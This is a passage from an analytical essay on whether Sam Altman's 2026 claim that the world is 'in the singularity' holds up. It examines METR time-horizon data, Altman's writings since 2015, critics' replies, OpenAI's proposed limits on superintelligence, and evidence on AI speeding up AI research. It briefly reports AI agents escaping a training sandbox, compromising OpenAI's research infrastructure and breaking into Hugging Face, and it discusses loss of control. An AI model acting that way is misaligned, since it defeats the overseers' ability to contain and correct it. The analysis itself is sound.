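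Some of this could come from changes in the test. METR has added longer tasks since 2025, and it warned in January 2026 that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. At that point it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

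Another difficulty is that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the easier range, a small improvement in a model would look like a large one. This can't explain the latest speed-up, however, because METR already put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at over two hours, which is beyond that range.

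Even if the doubling time really has shortened, it may not keep shortening. AI could have moved once from a slower exponential to a faster one, and for a while the data would look much the same as the start of a hyperbola. Taken at face value, the AI figures show the doubling time halving while the time horizon doubled nine or ten times. In von Foerster's formula, a single doubling of the population was enough to halve the doubling time. The AI figures would correspond to a p of only about 1.1, and to an infinite time horizon in the early 2030s. That date deserves less confidence than von Foerster's did because it comes from a few points on a changing test.

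An AI with finite abilities could also have an infinite time horizon. If it succeeded more than half the time on tasks of every length, its success curve would never cross 50%, and the time horizon would have no value. This would be a true mathematical singularity, but in the measure rather than in the AI's abilities. The AI could still fail at kinds of work that the test leaves out.

AI may be improving more slowly at those kinds of work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For 1 September 2026, the projection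 implied that AI could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam puts OpenAI's internal figure at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections required. The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction from another index, not a METR measurement, and four months is a short period for judging a growth rate. But Naam's figures are a reason not to treat the benchmark trend as the growth rate of AI in general.

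The other index, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In November METR used Anthropic's internal version of it to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The plausible range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of it.

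A single speed-up of this size fits a faster exponential as well as it fits a hyperbola. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the acceleration could compound, which would put p above 1. Index scores alone can't show whether growth is hyperbolic, because the shape of a curve depends on its units, and ability has no natural unit like the single person in a population count. In the worked example above, I becomes infinite at t = 10, but the same progress measured as 1 − 1/I is a straight line that rises from 0 to 1 over the same period.

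Computing power does have a natural unit, and its growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the doubling time was less than five months. So doubling times have shortened for time horizons and lengthened for new chips. The evidence for faster-than-exponential growth in AI's abilities is stronger than it was in early 2025, but it does not yet show hyperbolic growth.

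### The singularity as an analogy

Vinge and Kurzweil used "singularity" as an analogy, and neither expected anything to become infinite. Kurzweil forecast a billionfold increase in intelligence for 2045, which is about thirty doublings. Vinge's phrase "exponential runaway," taken literally, describes exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. He took from mathematics and physics the idea of a point where existing models stop working.

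Ulam was even more careful, writing only that progress "gives the appearance of approaching" a singularity, which he called "essential." In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, in any neighbourhood however small, rather than simply growing to infinity. Ulam and von Neumann both knew this meaning, which fits an unpredictable future better than it fits endless growth. But Ulam may have used "essential" in its everyday sense.

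Because Vinge and Kurzweil use "singularity" as an analogy, the objection that exponential curves never reach infinity does not apply to them. For the same reason, the shape of a growth curve cannot by itself show that the singularity has arrived. The evidence would have to be what AI can do, or a loss of foresight or control. The failure of a growth model would not be enough either. Von Foerster's formula began to lose accuracy in the 1990s because people were having fewer children, and nothing like a singularity followed.

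## What Altman means by the word

Altman did not define "singularity" in July, so we have to infer his meaning from how he has used the word and related ideas since 2015. At first he described a sudden and probably disastrous jump in machine intelligence. By 2025 he was describing a long, gradual rise that people hardly notice, and in late 2026 he returned to some of his earlier fears.

### The sudden jump of 2015

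Altman wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI. He called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He argued that the machine could be dangerous without hating people, because it might pursue some unrelated goal and use up resources that people depend on.

The word "singularity" does not appear in the post, but the mechanism it describes is close to Good's. Altman thought progress followed a "double exponential function," because people were improving programs and computers at an exponential rate and self-improving software would add further exponential gains. The simplest double exponential, 2^(2^t), runs 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the value stays finite at every date. Altman warned that development might look slow and then "all of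 a sudden go vertical," and that things could get out of control very quickly.

He added in parentheses that the change might be more gradual, so that "we may barely perceive it happening." This is close to the view he held ten years later. He also complained that people redefine machine intelligence whenever a program gets good at something, such as chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy*, which makes the field seem to be getting nowhere. In 2026 his critics accused him of the opposite, relaxing a definition so he could say the goal had been reached.

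In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology. He suggested, among other things, that software should need human intervention before each new round of self-improvement.

### The merge of 2017

In *The Merge*, published in December 2017, Altman wrote about when people and machines would merge, which most guesses in Silicon Valley put between 2025 and 2075. He said people used to call this the singularity, but many now avoided the word. He suggested that one reason might be that it "implies a single moment in time," whereas the merge looked like a gradual process. He believed that the merge had already started and was "a few years in."

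His evidence was mostly about people's habits. He said that phones told people what to do and when, that social media feeds determined how they felt, and that no single person understood the algorithms anymore. He admitted that he had become extremely addicted to the internet. He called this "co-evolution", in which AI changes people and people then improve the AI. His only example of technology improving itself was that people run AI on better computers and the AI works out how to build better chips.

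The merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot." Altman thought it was probably the best outcome available, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Without a merge, people might serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Although Altman believed in 2017 that the process was gradual, he did not believe it was safe. He still expected superhuman AI and wrote of double exponentials that "get away from you fast."

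The same day, a reader objected that Altman had changed the subject. Hudson (2017) wrote that the traditional singularity was a theory about prediction, in which machines at some point improve so fast that forecasting becomes pointless, whereas the merge was about human intelligence speeding up and assumed that the machines would want to take people along. Hudson also doubted that the merge had begun. Nine years later, after Altman had gone back to the word "singularity", his critics raised much the same two objections.

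### Unclear which side

In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)" (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Two to three thousand days from then would be between early 2030 and late 2032. If he still held roughly this estimate when he later claimed to be in the singularity, he could not have meant that superintelligence was already here.

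In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He explained that it could be about the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is a computer simulation, or about how it is impossible to know when the critical moment of a takeoff happens. On the second reading, there is a critical moment, but people can't tell whether they have passed it. This position falls between his 2015 view, in which the moment would probably have been obvious, and his essay five months after the post, in which he no longer seemed to think there was one.

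### The feedback loops of "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman opened his June 2025 essay with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He also wrote that humanity was only "close to building" superintelligence. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman did not explain the metaphor, and most of the essay is about several loops that each speed up progress with people still taking part:

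- **Science.** AI makes scientists more productive, and some of what they discover, such as better algorithms or new kinds of computing hardware, makes AI better. The loop closes only through discoveries of this sort. A biologist who works twice as fast doesn't improve AI by doing so.
- **AI research.** Researchers use the AI they have already built to help create the next one. This is the most direct loop, and Altman thought that perhaps nothing else about advanced AI was as significant.
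- **Money.** AI creates economic value, which attracts investment in data centres and chips, which run more powerful AI, which creates more value. Altman called this a flywheel and wrote that it had already started.
- **Robots.** People might have to build the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way." If those robots could then dig up and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, they could build more robots, as well as chip plants and data centres. Altman thought this was not far off, but it was still a forecast.

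Altman expected automated data-centre production to bring the cost of intelligence down to nearly the cost of electricity. By his figures, the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about three thousandths of a cent.

The loops could reinforce one another, since cheaper computing helps AI research and better AI earns more money. But a loop speeds up progress only as much as its weakest link allows, and the only figure Altman gave for any of the loops was a twofold or threefold gain in productivity that scientists had reported to him. The economist Robin Hanson asked why scientists' wages had not doubled or tripled too. Wages can lag behind productivity by years, so his question doesn't refute the figure, but it does show how little evidence there was for it.

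Altman wrote that the AI research loop in 2025 was not the same as an AI "completely autonomously updating its own code," and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement." This was a modest description of the loop at the time, though "larval" implies a prediction that it would develop into the full version.

Altman also changed the kind of growth he describes. His 2015 and 2017 posts described a double exponential, which gets steeper even on a logarithmic scale, while the "long arc of exponential technological progress" in the new essay would be a straight line on that scale. He did not explain the change.

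### Wonders that become routine

In his most quoted description of the process, Altman wrote, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He meant that people soon treat an astonishing ability as the least they can expect. Someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a beautiful novel. Altman expected that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable," even though it looks impossible to take in from a distance.

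OpenAI later gave the Turing test as an example. In the popular version of the test, a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that this milestone went "whooshing by" after people had talked about it for decades, and that they got some good new products and carried on with their lives.

The observation is accurate, but it is poor evidence for a singularity, because people also got used to electric light, air travel and smartphones. And if a singularity feels like ordinary life, an eventful year seems to support the claim but an uneventful one can't count against it.

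### Mowshowitz's objection

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz responded to Altman's essay almost line by line. His main complaint was that Altman used the calm before superintelligence as a guide to what would come after it. He wrote that the world becomes strange only once superintelligence is actually built. Someone who expected a violent transition would also have expected 2025 to look fairly normal, so the lack of strangeness isn't evidence for either a gentle or a violent transition.

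Mowshowitz also rejected Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything, because they can't adapt to something that kills them or compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are. In chess, after machines began to beat people, a person and a machine together could still beat a machine alone for a short time, until the person no longer added anything. He expected other kinds of work to go the same way, which would make the merge a passing phase, after which people would have nothing to manage and their work would no longer be needed.

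Altman's plan was to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Solving alignment means getting AI to act reliably on what people really want over the long term. Mowshowitz replied that the alignment part restates the goal without saying how to reach it. He also thought the two parts might conflict, because an AI that acts on what people collectively want can't always let each user do as they like.

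The best reply to Mowshowitz is that a gradual change can still end badly. Mowshowitz himself raised the possibility that people would lose power bit by bit, so his argument does little to weaken Altman's description of a transformation with no decisive moment. Altman could add that human habits slow the change. Mowshowitz partly attributed the calm of 2025 to such habits, writing that people don't know what AI can already do and mostly don't try it. In an August 2026 interview, translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), Altman said that after GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected AI to reshuffle the software industry quickly, and had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. He still clicked through his email and copied and pasted text by hand, although he had OpenAI's coding agent to do it for him.

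But inertia mainly slows the public's use of AI. It slows AI research much less inside a company whose staff are eager to automate that research, which is where Mowshowitz's storm would begin. His objection to "gentle" as a forecast therefore succeeds. Altman's conduct in late 2026 suggests he had come to treat gentleness as something people would have to secure through limits.

### The statement of July 2026

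Altman predicted in the 2025 essay that 2026 would likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights." The mathematical results of that spring and summer confirmed his prediction, and he pointed to results like these when he said in July that the world was now in the singularity.

People in the industry had been speaking this way for some time. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked in *Import AI 458* how to get his mind right "with living through the singularity" (Clark, 2026). He was writing about how AI was already changing his life and his company, and he used the phrase as though his readers would accept it.

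Altman's other statements from that summer also suggest that he meant something gradual. On 8 June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America in the 1920s (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). Electricity changed ordinary life gradually and unevenly as access spread. They also expected AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years," according to The Decoder. So less than seven weeks before the podcast, Altman still expected the decisive stage of self-improvement to come later. If he had changed his mind by 25 July, he would presumably have said so.

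One remark in the July interview fits this reading less well. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that for the first time in more than a decade he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence. He was talking as if the outcome were more or less settled, but he could be confident about where the process will lead without believing that it has got there.

### The proposal for limits

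On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They still thought building smarter AI was imperative, but they wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold.

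They proposed to measure progress by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten, on a suitable average, has a perplexity of 10. A better model assigns higher probabilities and gets a lower score. OpenAI called this its "closest approximation of model IQ," but perplexity scores compare models with one another, and there is no obvious way to convert them into how much smarter than people a model is. This may be why the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

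Altman and Brockman did not give a number for the first limit. Constantin adds that they also did not say who would check that companies obeyed the rules or what would happen to a company that broke them. They argued that the rules had to be shared, because otherwise cautious companies would fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was training it. OpenAI said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

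Altman was not alone in his concern. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a few hours earlier, Dario Amodei had called for a "speed limit" on AI development and delayed a stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Landymore thought the head of one of the largest AI companies worrying that AI was moving too fast sounded like a story from a satirical newspaper.

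### The eve of the singularity

Altman explained himself further on *The a16z Show*, the podcast of venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in an episode released on 6 December. He agreed with San Francisco's technology crowd that "we are on the eve of the singularity," as Stanciuc (2026) words it in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. He expected the next generation of models to invent things that were previously impossible to invent, from video games and chips to, perhaps, space elevators and nanobots.

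He was much less confident about full recursive self-improvement (RSI). Sanders quotes him as saying that his confidence that people could "push the button on full RSI" without anything going wrong for them was "not super-high." He wanted shared limits on how fast and how far it could go. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist," someone who generally wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and said he regretted having to reach this conclusion.

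Once models are much smarter than people, he said, it is hard to have any strong intuition about what they can do or how quickly. Limiting the gap would let people "still understand and make good predictions about the future," and things that people can't understand may also be harder to control. He did not want the limit to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter too. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the interview, he thought this might come from machines that explain things better, from discoveries in biology or from neural interfaces. Neural interfaces are a form of the merge he had written about in 2017.

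He admitted that his own intuitions had been failing. According to 凤凰网, he said that a year earlier he would have ruled out a computer that could prove a cipher unbreakable by any computation, but that he was now agnostic about all such questions. He also thought it would be hard to find an expert in AI or mathematics who had predicted in January what the models would do by December.

### Whether "in" and "on the eve of" can both be true

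The Express Tribune's *OpenAI CEO says humanity on 'eve of singularity'* (2026) compares three of Altman's statements: past the event horizon in June 2025, in the singularity in July 2026, and on its eve in December. Taken literally, the last two contradict each other, because the eve of an event comes before it.

The charitable reading is that he was speaking loosely about a period with a vague beginning. He used both forms in the same December interview. Besides the remark about the eve, he asked, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?" In the Chinese version he added that the strangest part of living through it so far has been how odd time feels. He also credited the "eve" phrase to other people and agreed with it. When one of his hosts compared the present to the Industrial Revolution, he suggested it would feel more like the Renaissance. Historians don't date the start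 of the Renaissance to a particular day, and someone living near its start could reasonably have said that it was beginning or that it was about to begin.

This explains Altman's loose wording better than it explains the order of his statements. If July 2026 was a borderline case, December should have been a clearer one, since AI had become considerably more capable in between. Altman would then have moved from "perhaps in" to "definitely in," but he moved the other way.

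On the critical reading, Altman had moved back towards the classical sense. When he argued for limits in December, he described all four of its conditions as dangers ahead: models much smarter than people, full recursive self-improvement, a future that people can't predict and a loss of control. On this reading, "eve" is the natural word, and by using it he conceded what the critics had said in July.

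The event horizon image also supports the critics. According to general relativity, someone who falls into a large black hole notices nothing unusual at the horizon, and the singularity still lies ahead. So a person can be past the horizon and just short of the singularity, which fits Altman's 2025 remark that things were less weird than they should be. But nobody who has crossed an event horizon can stop falling. If people can still agree on how far self-improvement goes, as Altman argued in December, they have not passed a point of no return. In 2017 he had written that the process "probably cannot be stopped."

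Altman had already worried about losing control in 2015, and in the August 2026 interview he named it as one of his two greatest fears, according to 虎嗅网. The other was that people would concentrate power in too few hands to prevent that loss of control. He also did not withdraw the July statement, so December was not a conversion. He most likely uses "singularity" in two senses without marking the difference, one for a period that has begun and one for the superintelligence and full RSI to which it may lead. "In" is true only of the first and "on the eve of" only of the second, so the two statements can both be true only if the word has a different sense in each.

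### A definition of the gradual sense

Altman's July claim is most plausible in the gradual sense of the word, which needs a more careful definition than he gave it. A definition close to his texts is that the world is in the singularity when AI, the people who use it, the money it earns and the machines it runs on speed one another up so strongly that technology advances much faster than it would without this feedback, over years and with no single decisive step.

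The definition deliberately does not require superintelligence, which Altman still expected in the future, or an AI that improves itself without people. It also does not require the robot loop, because that would have made his 2025 claim false by his own account. It leaves out wonders becoming routine because that has been true of most successful inventions.

Comparing the world with one that lacked these loops would test the claim. If AI researchers had to work without AI for a year and their progress fell by half, the AI research loop would be strong; if it fell by a twentieth, the loop would exist but would hardly matter. The similar test for the money loop is whether income from AI could pay for a large part of the new data centres or whether the building depends on investors' hopes. Nobody can run the first experiment on the whole industry, but researchers can estimate the result from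 how much work AI does and how much time it saves.

The claim would be false if AI saved little time on the steps that hold research back, such as running large experiments. It would also be false if investment collapsed because the expected income never came, or if companies and their customters adopted new abilities so slowly that faster research barely sped up change outside the laboratory. Altman's August remarks about inertia make slow adoption a real possibility. A single overnight leap to superintelligence would also make the claim false, because he uses the word for a gradual process.

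Whether 2026 qualifies depends on how fast "much faster" is. Altman's own example, a decade's research in a year, would be a tenfold speedup, which would probably exclude 2026. Twofold is a more reasonable minimum for something with such a dramatic name. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before is close to that, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI's help.

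Without a threshold of this kind, the definition would fit almost any modern date. The summer of 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name, would qualify in a weak sense, because engineers were already using computers in technical work, and some of that work led to better computers. The year 2016 would qualify more easily, since Altman said in 2017 that the merge was already under way and that AI was helping to design chips. An exponential curve can't separate these dates either, because no point on it is special.

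Comparing them with a world without the loops does separate them. In 1956 there was hardly any AI to remove. In 2016 removing it would have changed people's phones and social media feeds a good deal, but AI research only a little, because people still wrote nearly all the code and had nearly all the ideas. Altman seems to have drawn the same line. In July 2026 he said the singularity had been a distant dream at best ten years earlier, although in 2017 he had dated the merge to before then. He must therefore have meant something stronger by "singularity" than people and machines changing each other.

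However, the test can't single out July, or possibly even 2026. In June 2025, Altman wrote that the takeoff had started. Researchers were already using AI to help build AI, and these feedback loops grew stronger over the following year without any obvious break.

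## Self-improvement: what the condition requires and what AI does

In June 2025 Altman wrote that AI was already helping people build better AI. In July 2026 his critics said that AI could not improve itself. Both statements can be true, because people use "self-improvement" for at least four different things:

- *Self-editing*: a model changes its own weights while it is running. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.
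- *Assisted development*: AI writes code, training data or tools that people use to build its successor.
- *Autonomous research*: AI carries out the whole research cycle without people, from choosing a question to training the next model.
- *Compounding*: each turn of the cycle is faster than the last, because each new AI is better at research.

Any of these can happen without the others. A model could edit its weights every day and get no better. Autonomous research could slow down if improvements became harder to find. Compounding could begin while people still did part of the work, as long as AI sped up the rest by more each round. It would stall once the human part took up most of the time.

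Good's explosion starts when a machine designs machines better than any person can, so it requires autonomous research or something close to it. Assisted development isn't enough, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without an explosion. Self-editing isn't necessary, because Good's machines design other machines. The gains must also continue for many generations. Steady gains would eventually leave human intelligence far behind, but for an explosion to take only months or a few years, the gains must compound.

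### The frozen-weights argument

In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) argue that today's language models are not improving themselves. A company trains a model on an enormous amount of data, and the weights stop changing when training ends. To make itself smarter, an AI would have to change its weights as it ran, which today's models do not do. Riemer and Peter point out that the model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards and "learned nothing from what it did."

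They are right about the chatbots and agents that most people use. An agent can save notes or a program it has written and do better the next day, but its weights stay the same.

During training, however, the weights do change, partly in response to what the model does. In reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

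Researchers have also built models that edit themselves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a small model read a passage and write its own study notes, then retrained it on the notes. They rewarded it for notes that helped it answer questions about the passage from memory. It got 47% of the questions right, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But it forgot earlier passages as the edits accumulated, and it relied on a procedure designed entirely by people. Clark quotes Noeri, a start-up that says it is working on "living systems" that keep learning after deployment.

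The weaker premise is that an AI must change its own weights to count as improving itself, because a lineage of models can improve even if no single model does. For example, a compiler is a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use each version to build the next. The compilers get better even though no running copy alters itself. This may not literally be *self*-improvement, since a successor is arguably a different system, but that makes no important difference to Good's argument. If each of his machines designed a better one and was then switched off, the explosion would still happen.

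The lineage reply shows only that frozen weights do not rule out self-improvement. People with good tools might still be doing the improving, as Riemer and Peter also argue. They concede that models generate training data, tune prompts and write code for the software around them, but say all of this belongs to a "human-initiated training or engineering loop." This argument is better than the one about weights, and it depends on how much of the loop people still carry out.

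### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures on code. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

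Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies about the speed of research. A simple case described by a reader of his analysis shows another reason to be careful with the figure. Suppose a job is half coding and half other work, and neither can replace the other. Then faster coding can at most double the output. So unless coding used to take up nearly all of an engineer's time, either the other work has sped up too or much of the extra code adds little.

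Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees to compare their output using its best model with their output using no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

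Tests with a fixed goal are easier to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models and people is still fair.

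Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, shows how much such a gain can speed up real training. AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This is a clear case of an AI helping to improve its own line of models, but the gain is small, since it would take about 69 such gains in a row to halve the training time.

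In another Anthropic experiment, Claude did most of a research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week recovered 23% of this gap. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, recovered 97%. The agents worked 800 hours in total, far more than the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

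Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for AI than doing the work. Anthropic selected 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model five months earlier had reached 51%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

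### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman set two targets for OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says the company has met the first. It defines an intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research problems, some of which would take a skilled person several days.

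OpenAI based that judgment on its own measurements, and the published evidence only partly supports it. Success rates rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and the definition also includes longer tasks.

The most quoted figure in the post is the 3.1 agent-workdays that OpenAI's research organisation used for every workday of human labour in mid-August, up from less than one before June. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran. Eight hours spent on a hopeless idea count as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure shows how much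 work OpenAI hands to agents, "not how many researchers those agents can replace."

OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Some of this increase must be due to hardware, because OpenAI's computing power had grown a great deal over the same period.

### Who still makes the decisions

At both companies, people choose the goals, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to do to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People at OpenAI were also able to interrupt the cycle. On 20 July, five days before the podcast came out, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut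 down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

Anthropic describes a similar division of labour, in which people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. It says AI cannot yet design its own successor without help ("We are not there yet").

People can be in charge without doing all the checking. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before the company merges them, and human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. A person who approves work without time to understand it still makes the decision, but AI has determined most of what is being approved. Riemer and Peter's phrase "human-initiated" would still be accurate if people only started the process and AI did nearly everything that Good's argument requires.

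People were doing much more than that in 2026. If the researchers had stopped work in July, the agents would have finished their tasks and the cycle would have ended. The researchers would have continued without the AI, but more slowly.

### How much AI speeds up the research

The best estimate of the difference in speed comes from METR's November assessment, which estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR warned that much of the evidence it saw could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

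Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that researchers' labour has to speed up about 10 times to double the overall pace of AI progress. An AI's capability depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to her estimate, although it is another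 self-report.

Tadepalli challenges the assumption that only labour increased. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour, but doubling both labour and computing is enough. After counting the extra computing, he estimates AI's share of the acceleration at below half.

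Anthropic has more computing power than it used to. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals don't show how much went to experiments, so they support Tadepalli's explanation but don't confirm his number.

The disagreement affects the two senses of "singularity" differently. Computing power that a company buys because its AI is useful is part of the money loop in Altman's gradual sense, but it doesn't support Good's argument, in which the machines' own design ability drives the growth.

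Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that Kaplan wrote "most," so the largest models may have used more.

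If bigger training runs had produced most of the gains, self-improvement would depend on building more chip factories and power stations. Better algorithms don't require new factories, so research can drive progress, and AI can do research. But Kaplan's statement covers years in which people came up with nearly all the ideas, and he still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also says that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which suggests that this isn't already happening.

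Progress sped up more sharply in OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) measures how well 13 of them predicted text before reinforcement learning, using the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The faster rate is based on only a few months of data, and larger models could have caused it instead of better algorithms. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

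### Thorstad's objections

Even if AI is speeding up research now, the speed-up might soon end. As Harris summarizes them, most of Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis are reasons to expect this.

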